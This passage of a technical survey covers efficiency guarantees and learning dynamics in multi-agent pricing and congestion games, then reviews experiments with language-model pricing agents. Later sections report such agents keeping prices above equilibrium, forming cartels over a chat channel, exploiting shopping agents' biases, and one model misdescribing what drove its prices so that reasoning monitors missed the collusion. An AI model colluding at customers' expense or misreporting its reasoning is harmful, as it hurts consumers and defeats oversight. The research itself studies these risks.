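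The theorem on diagonal dominance gives a guarantee for other baselines too. Let f be the baseline as a share of equilibrium revenue, and let g = μ² ÷ (4(1 − μ)), the largest possible gain from coordination. If f is below 1, the ratio is at least

(1 − f) ÷ (1 − f + g).

The same formula covers fixed costs if f is their share of equilibrium revenue. In the example with a fixed cost of 40, f is 0.9 and g is 0.125, which gives 0.44. With the same f and μ = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.97. High fixed costs therefore lower the guarantee only slightly when coupling is weak, but at μ = 0.5 a business with thin margins could lose more than half of its potential profit.

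Some equilibria still perform badly when measured against a baseline. In the machine example, if the baseline is the outcome where both agents share a machine, the coin toss achieves half of the possible improvement, whatever constant we subtract. But the other construction by Piliouras and colleagues has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Each agent's cost is 1 in one of them and w in the other, and an agent that deviates from either has a cost of w + 1. Measured against an outcome where both agents have a cost of w + 1, the worse equilibrium achieves only 1/w of the possible improvement, so the loss is real and can be made arbitrarily large by increasing w.

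Apt and Schäfer propose a different measure, the selfishness level, which does not change when constants are added to payoffs. It is the smallest multiple of the joint objective that, when added to every agent's payoff, makes a joint optimum an equilibrium. For the pricing example it is infinite, because a tiny price cut at the joint optimum raises the agent's own revenue but has almost no effect on total revenue, so no finite multiple is enough. It is also infinite for identical substitutes at any μ above zero, so it is the same whether the loss is 0.3% or 67%.

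### Who gets the total

A total also doesn't show how the agents share it. In the earlier market where one agent influences nine others, the best plan without negative sales cuts the influencer's revenue from 324 to 0. An independent seller would want at least 324 in compensation, and the other nine could afford it because they gain 830 between them.

The planner's prices can also help some customers and hurt others. In the earlier example with cross-effects of opposite signs, the planner would lower the first price from 5.88 to 5 and raise the second from 3.53 to 5. This would benefit people who buy only the first product at the expense of people who buy only the second. The efficiency ratio doesn't include these effects on customers.

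Piliouras and colleagues suggest comparing each agent's result with what it could secure even if all the others worked against it. Suppose ten agents share two machines, and the cost to each is again the number of agents on its machine. If all ten choose the same machine, the efficiency ratio is 0.5, which satisfies the classical guarantee of 0.4. But each agent's cost is 10, when it could have limited its expected cost to 5.5 by choosing a machine with a coin toss. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because any agent would gain by moving to the empty machine, but a designer who accepts any outcome with a high enough ratio would accept it. Protecting individual agents therefore requires a separate minimum for each agent's result.

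## Whether agents reach the equilibrium

Best responses converge in the linear pricing game, but an agent can calculate a best response only if it knows its own demand curve and the prices the others have just charged. A deployed pricing agent may know neither and see only its own sales. Chen and colleagues argue that sales data are enough, because diagonal dominance makes the game strongly monotone and independent learning algorithms converge in such games. This holds for agents that run suitable algorithms. Agents that react too strongly, fit the wrong model of demand or plan several rounds ahead can end up away from the equilibrium, sometimes with efficiency far below the floor.

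### From dominance to strong monotonicity

Two-sided dominance makes the linear pricing game strongly monotone, and the curvature bound from the efficiency proof also shows how strongly. If two sets of prices differ by t₁, …, tₙ, the sum that defines strong monotonicity is at most

−(2 − μ) × (sum of dᵢtᵢ²),

where dᵢ is again the size of agent i's own-effect. The constant α in the definition is therefore at least 2 − μ times the smallest own-effect, which is 1.5 in the first two-agent example. At the equilibrium, every agent's marginal revenue (the slope of its revenue in its own price) is zero, so the inequality means that the marginal revenues at any other prices point, on the whole, back towards the equilibrium. Agents can follow them without knowing anything about each other.

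### Learning from slopes and learning from payoffs

The simplest way to follow marginal revenue is gradient ascent: an agent raises its price when its marginal revenue is positive and lowers it when it is negative, by an amount proportional to the slope. Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, study agents that see only a noisy estimate of their own slope. The permitted actions form a bounded convex set, the noise averages zero, and the expected squared length of the list of estimates is at most G². If each agent multiplies its estimate in round t by 1/(α(t + 1)), the expected squared distance from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most

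4G² ÷ (α²T).

In the first example, with prices between 0 and 10 and no noise, G² is at most 325, so the bound is about 578/T. This guarantees a squared distance of at most 0.01 after about 58,000 rounds. If both agents start at a price of 0, they need only 95. The bound is loose because it also covers noisy estimates.

The step size contains α, which depends on the whole interaction matrix, and no single agent knows that matrix. Jordan and colleagues remove the need to know α by using a random step size. In each round, an agent draws a random whole number, and its step is √(1 + largest draw so far) ÷ (t + 1). The largest draw keeps growing slowly, so the steps eventually become large enough for any α. Convergence is slightly slower, at a rate of log³T/T instead of 1/T.

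The method also limits an agent's regret when its rivals use other methods. Regret is the difference between what the agent's best fixed action would have earned over all T rounds and what the agent actually earned. If the agent's payoff is strongly concave in its own action, its regret grows only as log²T, whatever the others do.

But an agent needs an estimate of its slope, and it can't get one from revenue figures alone. Some businesses can observe the slope easily. For example, a shop that stocks perishable goods can estimate it from whether it sold out, which is the main application Jordan and colleagues use. A seller that sets prices usually has to experiment to estimate its slope.

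Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, cover agents that see only their own payoffs. The idea is to perturb the action at random and infer the slope from the result. Suppose both agents in the first example plan to charge 6.67, and agent 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.5. It divides its revenue by 0.5 and reverses the sign if it subtracted. If agent 2 charges exactly 6.67, agent 1 earns 44.2 either way, so its estimate is +88.4 or −88.4. The average is 0, which is the correct slope, but each single estimate is wildly wrong. This noise slows learning down:

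| What each agent observes | Expected squared distance after T rounds, up to a constant | Increase in rounds needed to cut the typical distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy slope, α known | 1/T | 100 times |
| Noisy slope, α unknown | log³T/T | Somewhat more than 100 times |
| Own payoff only, α known | n/√T, times logarithmic factors | About 10,000 times |

Here n is the number of quantities the agents choose. No algorithm that receives only payoffs can improve on the last rate by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires that actions be bounded, that the slopes of the payoffs change smoothly, and that every agent use the same algorithm.

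In simulations, Lin and colleagues let 10 to 100 firms choose quantities in a Cournot market. After 1,000 rounds, the firms' distance from equilibrium was roughly 5% to 46% of the equilibrium's size. In the eight markets with the higher demand, an older algorithm with a worse theoretical convergence rate came closer to equilibrium. An agent that changes its price once a day would need almost three years for 1,000 rounds, and demand is unlikely to stay the same that long.

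Lin and colleagues add that a strictly diagonally dominant interaction matrix is enough for strong monotonicity in pricing. If all agents have equal weights, row dominance alone does not guarantee strong monotonicity, and a leader with enough followers is again a counterexample. The theorem allows unequal weights, which restore strong monotonicity in such a case, but each agent then has to know its own weight.

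### How large a step is safe

Many practical systems use a fixed step instead of one that shrinks. In the first two-agent example, let both agents update their prices at the same time by

new pᵢ = pᵢ + s × (10 − 2pᵢ + 0.5pⱼ),

where s is the step size. If both prices deviate from 6.67 by the same amount, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − 1.5s. If they deviate by equal amounts in opposite directions, the factor is 1 − 2.5s. Every deviation is a mixture of these two patterns, so the prices converge from every starting point only if both factors lie between −1 and 1, which requires s < 0.8.

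| Step size s | Factor for equal deviations | Factor for opposite deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Converges |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Converges at the fastest rate |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 | Opposite deviations never die out |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Opposite deviations grow |

A step of 0.5 takes each agent exactly to its best response.

At s = 1, agents that start with identical prices still converge, but any difference between the prices grows. Suppose prices must stay between 0 and 10 and the agents start at 7.67 and 5.67, close to the equilibrium. After a few rounds they approach a cycle in which one charges 10 and the other charges 0, and then they swap. The agent that charges 10 sells nothing and the other gives its product away, so total revenue is zero. The equilibrium is still unique and earns 8/9 of the optimum, but these agents never reach it.

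Diagonal dominance gives a simple rule for avoiding this. If all prices are within e of their equilibrium values and agent i uses a step sᵢ, its next price is within

(|1 − 2sᵢdᵢ| + sᵢμdᵢ) × e

of its equilibrium value. The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever sᵢ < 2 ÷ ((2 + μ)dᵢ). For μ = 0.5 and an own-effect of size 1, this is the limit of 0.8 again. Since μ is below 1, a step of 2 ÷ (3dᵢ) is always safe. An agent can therefore choose its step from its own-effect alone, without knowing how many others there are.

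An agent does need to know roughly how much its own action affects its own results. If raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1,000 instead of 1, the safe step size is 1,000 times smaller.

Agents that share a common pool have no such rule. The pool game is strongly monotone for any number of agents, so gradient ascent can converge even where simultaneous best responses cycle. But the step size must be below 2/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for three agents and 0.02 for ninety-nine, so a step size that worked before can fail after more agents join.

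### Cycles and chaos in congestion games

Piliouras and colleagues show how much efficiency agents can lose when a fixed learning rate is too large for a shared resource. Very many drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each road rises as the p-th power of its traffic, for a fixed number p. The even split is both the equilibrium and the joint optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that shifts probability towards the faster road. How strongly they react depends on a number a, roughly the learning rate times the p-th power of total traffic.

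The even split is stable if

a < 2ᵖ⁺¹ ÷ p.

Above this threshold, the traffic swings between the roads in a two-day cycle. As a grows, nearly everyone takes the same road each day. A road that carries all the traffic takes each driver 2ᵖ times as long as one that carries half, so the efficiency ratio falls towards 1/2ᵖ. This limit is 0.5 for p = 1 and about 0.06 for p = 4.

More traffic can start the cycle even if the drivers never change their learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the even split becomes unstable when total traffic exceeds about 38 units for p = 1, or about 3 units for p = 4. For linear costs, *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that however small the fixed learning rate, enough traffic causes chaos if the equilibrium is not an even split. Chaos here means that paths from uncountably many starting points never settle into a cycle and repeatedly move close together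 and apart again. Piliouras and colleagues also find chaos under ordinary gradient descent. At one point they call the state with the 2ᵖ loss chaotic, but it is a regular cycle, and the chaos occurs in games with unequal roads.

Averages can hide these problems. In the two-day cycle, each road carries half of the traffic on average, so an engineer who looks only at weekly totals would think the system is in equilibrium.

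Piliouras and colleagues accept that a small enough learning rate would work, but argue that drivers would need to know the total traffic and the power p to find it. A rate that shrinks over time eventually becomes small enough, but this can take a very long time. With m roads and a rate proportional to 1/√t in round t, the number of rounds needed for a small relative error grows like m²ᵖ, a factor of 100 million for ten roads and p = 4. These results are less worrying for weakly coupled sellers, who can set a safe rate from their own demand.

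### Models that leave out the other agents

A pricing agent can also fit a demand curve to its past prices and sales, and use the curve to set its next price. The curve usually leaves out the other agents' prices, because the agent cannot see them or because a simpler model needs less data. This omission is harmless if the other agents' prices move independently of the agent's own, but not if they move together.

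In the first example, suppose that whenever agent 1's price is 1 higher than usual, agent 2's price is on average r higher. Agent 1 then estimates that a price rise of 1 costs it 1 − 0.5r sales, when the true figure is 1. If both agents do this and settle at a common price, that price is

10 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5r).

With r = 0, this gives the equilibrium price of 6.67. With r = 1, it gives 10, the joint optimum, because each agent mistakes the effect of raising both prices for the effect of raising its own. With r = −1, the price is 5, which yields 75% of the optimal revenue, below the 8/9 floor.

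*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that prices can start to move together by themselves. The sellers in the paper first try independent random prices, then repeatedly fit a demand curve and charge the best price on it. Own-effects exceed the combined cross-effects, so the market satisfies two-sided dominance. Suppose the two agents in the example first try prices very close to 5. Each then moves to about 6.25, its best response. Each agent's sales fall by only 0.625, because the other agent has raised its price too. Each concludes that it loses half a unit of sales for each unit it raises its price, and moves to 10.

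This agrees with their theorem on symmetric sellers, which covers the limit of very little initial variation and very long runs. Sellers that start below the equilibrium price, or above the jointly optimal one, end at the jointly optimal price. Sellers that start between those two prices stay where they started. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all combinations of average starting prices lead to prices above equilibrium. The effect also appeared in simulations of the Boston rental market with nonlinear demand and different products.

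Earlier work had shown that sellers can end up at many different prices. According to Baek and colleagues, Cooper and co-authors (2015) proved that sellers with such models can settle at prices below, at or above the equilibrium, depending on a short initial history. *Competitive Demand Learning* (2020) describes a result in which sellers who know the intercept of their demand curve converge to the cooperative price. The example shows why. If agent 1 knows that it would sell 10 units when all prices are zero, and sees sales of 10 − 0.5p when both agents charge p, it attributes the whole drop to its own price and estimates a slope of −0.5.

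Agents can go wrong in this way without a demand model. Baek and colleagues describe a 2021 paper by Hansen and co-authors on two sellers that run the same deterministic trial-and-error algorithm in a market without noise. From the third round on, the sellers always make the same choice. In the example, an agent that only sees rounds in which the two prices are equal would find that 10 earns the most.

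The payoff-only method of Lin and colleagues avoids this because each agent draws its perturbations independently. If both agents used the same random seed, each would estimate the effect of raising both prices together, and their prices would also move toward 10.

Independent experiments that never stop would therefore help, but at a cost. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. If their experiments become rare over time, prices settle at a level that depends on chance. If the sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the equilibrium, but the sellers permanently lose some revenue. In the example, random price changes of ±1 would cost each agent an average of 1 out of 44.4 per round. Sellers that include their rivals' prices in the model avoid this permanent loss. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic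 Pricing* (2026) also cites evidence that prices above equilibrium may disappear when sellers use different algorithms.

These errors often raise total revenue, so the sellers may have no reason to correct them. (Whether such pricing amounts to collusion is a separate question.)

### When best responses never settle

Some games have no equilibrium without randomisation, or have one that best responses never reach. For these games, *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) predicts play with sink equilibria instead. In each round, a randomly chosen agent switches to a best response. Play eventually enters a set of outcomes that it cannot leave, where every outcome can be reached from every other. A sink equilibrium is the long-run distribution of play over such a set. The "price of sinking" is the average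 joint objective in the worst sink equilibrium, divided by the value of the joint objective at its optimum.

In the linear pricing game with two-sided dominance, best responses converge to the Nash equilibrium, so the price of sinking equals the price of anarchy. In other games, the price of sinking can be far lower. A smoothness argument, which bounds the price of anarchy from payoff inequalities alone, gives no useful bound on the price of sinking. Konda and colleagues prove this with a two-agent game whose best outcome is worth 1. Each agent gains slightly by leaving that outcome, and they end up cycling forever among four outcomes worth nothing to the group, because one agent wants to match the other, who wants to avoid a match.

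Guarantees are possible if every agent's payoff stays close to the joint objective. In one application, agents choose between two radio channels to avoid interference, and each has its own slightly wrong estimates of who interferes with whom. Konda and colleagues guarantee a ratio of 1/3 with perfect estimates. If the estimates are only accurate to within a factor of 0.9, the guarantee falls to 0.23 for ten agents and 0.05 for a hundred.

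### Language-model agents and the choice of game

Agents built on language models need not follow any of these learning rules. In the experiments in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, the agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so none could read another's instructions or reasoning. A coordinator collected their simultaneous choices and reported the results. Deployed agents may not be isolated in this way, because they may have ways to communicate.

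The outcome depended on the agents' instructions. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the instructions did not specify the number of rounds, play became unstable and varied with the model.

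A third prompt, given to two agents bidding for shares of a resource, added the hint that they would keep the same shares and pay less if both lowered their bids by the same factor. It also included advice to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. Over successive ten-round runs, the agents moved close to the joint optimum. In a symmetric version, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 at equilibrium, but each would earn 0.9 if both bid 0.1.

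The agents also learned to cooperate in a two-agent Cournot game, where each chose a quantity x and earned x × (15 − total quantity). Both started at the equilibrium quantity of 5. One agent then cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at the joint optimum of 3.75. This raised the efficiency ratio from 8/9 to 1. When the experimenters made one agent increase its quantity to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, more than its best response of 4.69, and returned to 3.75 after the first agent reduced its quantity. Cooperation weakened in the last two rounds, when the agents had little or nothing left to gain from maintaining it.

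In games with more agents, the agents cooperated only when each could see the others' individual actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff. Agents with very different valuations played best responses.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. The published results come from one model and a few runs, and the cooperative prompt stated the strategy that the agents then followed. The paper also describes the agents' behaviour with a "trust" weight and a "stability" weight, but each action gives only one equation for these two unknowns, so other pairs of weights would fit equally well.

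Still, game theory offers a simple explanation for the difference between the first prompt and the others. If both agents charge 10 in the first pricing example, an agent that cuts its price to 7.5 gains 6.25 in that round. If the other agent then returns to the equilibrium price permanently, the first loses 5.56 in every later round. An agent that cares only about the current round will cut its price, while one that counts two or more later rounds will not. The prompt and the horizon therefore determine which game the agents play, even if the interaction matrix stays the same.

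A longer horizon does not always help the group. By the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, sufficiently patient agents with no known last round can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the example with prices between 0 and 10, an agent can guarantee itself 25, even if the other charges 0. The repeated game therefore has equilibria with total revenue anywhere from just above 50 to 100, and its price of anarchy is about 0.5, compared with 0.889 when the game is played once.

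## Agents that set prices

The efficiency guarantee depends on a market's coupling parameter μ being well below 1 and on the agents ending up at the Nash equilibrium. Economists have estimated demand for enough products to give a rough idea of μ. In experiments, many pricing agents end up at prices well above the equilibrium.

### Coupling under logit demand

The logit model is a common alternative to linear demand. Each customer buys one unit of one product or nothing at all, and the share of customers who choose product i is

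sᵢ = exp(vᵢ − λpᵢ) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(vⱼ − λpⱼ) over all j),

where vᵢ is the product's appeal and λ is the customers' sensitivity to price. The remaining share, s₀, buys nothing. The own-effect is −λsᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and the cross-effect of product j's price is λsᵢsⱼ, so

row ratio of agent i = (sum of sⱼ over j ≠ i) ÷ (1 − sᵢ) = 1 − s₀/(1 − sᵢ).

The cross-effects are symmetric, so the column ratio equals the row ratio. When an agent raises its price, the customers it loses spread over the other options in proportion to those options' shares. A fraction s₀/(1 − sᵢ) of them stop buying, and the rest buy from other sellers. Logit demand therefore satisfies two-sided dominance whenever some customers buy nothing. The product with the smallest share has the highest ratio, and no ratio exceeds 1 − s₀.

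Suppose each of ten products has 5% of the customers and the other half of the customers buy nothing. Then μ is 1 − 0.5/0.95, or 0.47, and the bound for linear demand is 0.90. If each product instead has 9% and the other 10% buy nothing, μ is 0.89 and the bound is 0.36.

These bounds are only indicative because logit demand is not jointly concave. For identical sellers with a constant cost per unit, we can compare the bounds with the true ratio of total profits. Each agent's equilibrium markup is 1/(λ(1 − sᵢ)), while the planner's markup is 1/(λs₀), with s₀ measured at the planner's prices.

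| Market at equilibrium | Customers who buy nothing | μ | Linear bound | True efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten products with 5% each | 50% | 0.47 | 0.904 | 0.898 |
| Ten products with 9% each | 10% | 0.89 | 0.357 | 0.568 |
| Two products with 47% each | 6% | 0.89 | 0.353 | 0.661 |

In the first market, the true ratio is slightly below the supposed lower bound. As all prices rise from the equilibrium, sales fall more and more slowly, so the planner keeps more customers than if sales fell in a straight line. In the other two markets, at least nine in ten customers buy something at equilibrium. Sales then fall faster and faster at first as prices rise, which limits the planner's gain, and the true ratio is well above the bound.

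The two-product market comes from a 2020 paper on pricing algorithms by Emilio Calvano and co-authors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also uses it. Each unit costs 1 to make, the equilibrium price is 1.47 and the jointly optimal price is 1.92. At the higher price, 27% of customers buy nothing and the coupling is only 0.57, which would suggest a floor of 0.84 on the equilibrium's efficiency ratio, but the true ratio is 0.66. Someone who measures the coupling while prices are high can badly overestimate how efficient the equilibrium would be.

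When each agent sells one product, the equilibrium is unique and simultaneous best responses converge to it. This is because the slopes of agent i's best response, found by differentiating the markup formula, add up to sᵢ times its row ratio, and this sum is always below 1. Near the equilibrium of the two-product market, each round multiplies the largest gap from the equilibrium prices by about 0.42. Morrow and Skerlos (2010), in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand*, prove that an equilibrium also exists when firms sell several products each, although they doubt that it adequately describes how such firms set prices.

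### Cereals and cars

When economists model demand for real products, they usually let customers differ in tastes and price sensitivity. The cross-effects in the two sets of estimates below are still symmetric, so one ratio per product again covers both its row and its column.

American supermarket data from 1988 to 1992 cover 25 brands of breakfast cereal. For ten of the largest and best-known brands, a price rise of 1% reduces a brand's own sales by between 2.3% and 4.3%. The same rise changes the sales of any other brand by at most 0.33%, and usually by much less. These small effects can add up because every brand has 24 rivals.

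The published profit margins give a rough estimate of the total cross-effects. Researchers can observe prices and sales but usually not costs, so they infer the margin that would make the observed prices optimal. The inferred median margin is 35.8% of the price if each cereal brand maximises its own profit, and 72.6% if one owner sets all 25 prices. A single brand's markup equals its sales divided by its own-effect. If all markups are equal, the joint owner's markup is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − column ratio). The typical column ratio is therefore about 1 − 35.8/72.6, or 0.51, and the linear bound is 0.88. The joint margin is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 62% to 97%, which would put the ratio between 0.42 and 0.63.

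Cars appear to be more tightly coupled. The estimates here use annual American sales of up to 150 models. When a model's price rises slightly, about 20% of the buyers it loses buy no new car, so the other models gain about 80% of them. But the result depends heavily on the demand model:

| Market and demand model | Typical ratio | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cereals, varied customers | 0.51 | 0.88 |
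| Cars, price sensitivity varies with income | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Cars, everyone equally sensitive to price | 0.11 | 0.997 |

The last row uses the same sales data as the row above it. The data count every household as a potential buyer, and in a typical year more than 90% of households buy no new car. A buyer who gives up on one car is likely to buy another. But a model without differences in price sensitivity behaves much like plain logit, which predicts that most of these buyers will buy nothing, because that is the most common choice. An analyst who fits plain logit to such a market could conclude that coordination is worth almost nothing when it might be worth a great deal.

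Dominance holds in all three rows, but the ratios shown are typical values, while μ is the largest ratio. They are also for the case where a separate agent prices each product, but cereal makers and car makers each own many products.

Diagonal dominance fails when products are identical and customers always choose the cheapest. An agent that undercuts its rival by a cent takes all of the rival's customers, so every sale it gains is one the rival loses. The agents' payoffs also jump where their prices are equal, so the slopes in the interaction matrix don't exist there. The equilibrium price is close to cost, so the sellers earn almost nothing and their efficiency ratio is close to zero.

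### Shopping agents that compare prices

AI agents that shop for customers could push a market towards this extreme. A person may stay with a familiar shop to avoid the effort of searching, but software can check every seller before each purchase. Suppose shopping agents halve the influence of personal taste relative to price and quality in the two-product logit market. The equilibrium price falls from 1.47 to 1.25, the coupling rises from 0.89 to 0.998, and the sellers' efficiency ratio drops from 0.66 to 0.34, which benefits the customers.

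Nobody seems to have measured whether shopping agents have this effect in practice, and other effects are possible. An agent that advises against unnecessary purchases would lead more customers to buy nothing, which lowers the coupling. Sellers may also learn to manipulate the agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of shopping agents built on language models. These strategies harm customers without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

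### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and co-authors had two Q-learning algorithms set the prices in the logit market. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action. According to Fish and colleagues, the algorithms ended up charging more than the equilibrium price, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The algorithms' strategies resembled reward and punishment. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for several periods before gradually returning to the earlier price.

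Many researchers call this algorithmic collusion, but the term has several meanings. Some people use it only for algorithms that learn to avoid competition without explicit instructions, while others include any use of pricing algorithms that lets competitors weaken price competition (American Antitrust Institute, 2025).

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with GPT-4. Two agents set prices over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, punishment or the nature of the competitor. The agents could communicate only through their prices and had no access to the demand function.

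The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. In the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the equilibrium, but prices were much higher with the first. Total profit with the first prompt was close to the joint optimum, so the efficiency ratio was near 1, compared with 0.66 at the equilibrium. In some runs, the agents charged more than a monopolist would.

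The agents' notes suggest that they may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Among 88,419 sentences, Fish and colleagues found 239 that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affect prices, they returned to an early period of each run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that fear of a price war can raise prices, but it is less clear how often it did so in the original runs, because so few of the sentences mentioned one.

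The pattern of prices fits this explanation. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own, and this response faded over several periods. It was stronger and lasted longer with the prompt that led to higher prices.

### Deployment can matter more than the model

The same type of language model can also compete fiercely. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and the sellers split them if their prices are equal. Total profit is highest when both sellers charge the maximum permitted price.

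The analysis starts with a tournament between seven standard learning algorithms. In 25 of the 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against itself, prices were close to the equilibrium after ten million periods, and the sellers' efficiency ratio was roughly 0.13 or lower. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that chooses the action with the highest plausible payoff. Two UCB sellers kept prices so high that their efficiency ratio was 0.93.

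Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods to converge, which is more than a year at one price change per minute.

Bichler and colleagues then deployed language models in two main ways. In the first, similar to the setup of Fish and colleagues, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full history, including its rival's prices. In the second, the agent sees a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, chooses the probabilities with which a program draws its prices. When two agents of the first type competed, they kept prices well above the equilibrium, even with identical goods. When two agents of the second type competed, prices quickly fell close to the equilibrium.

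To find out which difference mattered, the researchers returned to the logit market and changed one feature at a time, running each variant five times. Prices stayed high both when the agent had to choose from 21 fixed prices and when it chose probabilities. They fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price or replaced the full history with a summary. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

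Information also changed what the agents wrote about. Agents with full histories and visible rival prices discussed the competitor in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war. Agents with summaries and hidden rival prices did so in only 3% to 6%, and wrote instead about which of their own prices had worked. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of this second group with a simple rule that mostly repeats recent prices, favours the profitable ones and rarely tries anything higher. When two sellers both follow this rule, their prices drift down together.

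An agent that sees only its own results is close to the learning modules Chen and colleagues have in mind. Reassuringly, this deployment ends near the equilibrium. But a firm that wants higher profits has a reason to give its agent more information.

The low-price deployment also earned 71% to 72% of total profit over 2,000 periods against four slower, standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. The agent with full histories also did well against a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it after a period without one. The agent matched the rule's price from the third period on, so both made sales and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows how easily an agent can reach high prices together with a predictable competitor.

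Agents that can talk to each other may not need such signals. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated market in which sellers had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise their total profit. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set price floors. In one message, an agent proposed a common price for the next round and asked the others not to undercut it.

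Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, conclude that monitoring agents' stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against such behaviour. They tested nine language models in markets of two and three sellers, checking whether each model's stated reasoning matched both its intentions and the factors that actually drove its prices. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but misdescribed what drove its prices. The model that best described what drove its prices also charged more than the equilibrium price in both kinds of market, so an honest explanation is no sign of competitive pricing.

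### A higher ratio and worse prices

In these experiments, the agents often do better than the efficiency guarantee requires, because they cooperate at the customers' expense. Take 100 potential customers in the two-product logit market:

| Price of each product | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Sellers' efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash equilibrium) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 0.66 |
| 1.92 (joint optimum) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 1 |
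| 2.10 | 63.0 | 21.3 | 0.93 |

Moving from the equilibrium to the joint optimum earns the sellers 22.9 and costs the customers 38.8. The efficiency ratio rises because it counts only the sellers' gain. At a price of 2.10, above the joint optimum, both sides do worse than at 1.92, but the ratio is still much higher than at the equilibrium.

Between independent sellers, a ratio close to 1 is therefore a warning sign unless their products are only weakly coupled.

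Weak coupling reduces the incentive to cooperate. When μ is 0.1, sellers in the linear game can gain at most 0.3% by cooperating, which would hardly be worth risking a price war or a fine. The customers' loss shrinks more slowly as coupling weakens. With two identical substitutes and the same μ, joint pricing costs customers about twenty times what the sellers gain. Agents that drift to high prices by accident would therefore still do real harm in such a market.

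### Pricing algorithms in use

Automated pricing is common. *Institutional AI* cites work from 2016 that found repricing software was widespread on Amazon's marketplace. Companies are starting to use language models as well. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's platform for second-hand goods, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

There is much less evidence about how these systems affect prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Adams and co-authors, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is consistent with the experiments, but weaker competition isn't the only possible explanation. Even a monopolist may raise its markup when it learns more about its demand curve, and firms whose markups are already growing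 may be more likely to invest in AI. Evidence that markups rise more when a firm's close rivals also adopt such software would better support the explanation of weaker competition.

Prices that people set can be close to the equilibrium. In the cereal market, accounting data suggest an actual margin of about 46%. Demand estimates imply a margin of 42% if each company maximises the profit on its own brands, and 73% if all companies set prices together. The data are from long before AI pricing, but they show that experienced sellers who watch each other for years don't necessarily end up at the joint optimum.

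### Disputes over the collusion findings

Critics of the Q-learning experiments doubted that any firm would use such an algorithm, because it needs long and costly training and a competitor can easily exploit it. Bichler and colleagues add that later work found the high prices depended on how much the algorithms explore, how researchers tune them, the market, and whether the sellers use the same method. In their own tests, PPO, another algorithm designed to maximise long-run reward, usually moved towards the equilibrium, so an algorithm that plans ahead does not necessarily keep prices high.

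The objection about training is much weaker for language models, which reach high prices within 300 periods and need no special preparation. But other algorithms can still exploit them. Bichler and colleagues matched their agent with full histories against "coin betting", an algorithm that uses the rival's prices to work out what each of its own possible prices would have earned. Coin betting stayed just below the agent's high price and took 71% of total profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell, which a run of 100 periods would have missed. A high price may therefore last only until someone introduces a better algorithm.

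Another objection is that most experiments pit identical agents against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use private prompts and different models, information and update schedules, and asks whether cooperation survives these differences. Fish and colleagues found high prices even with different pricing algorithms, unequal demand and random noise. Bichler and colleagues found less uniform results. In some of their mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less, and the first then occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Prices kept moving but could stay above cost for both sellers. Differences between agents can therefore break cooperation or merely change its form, depending on what each agent can see.

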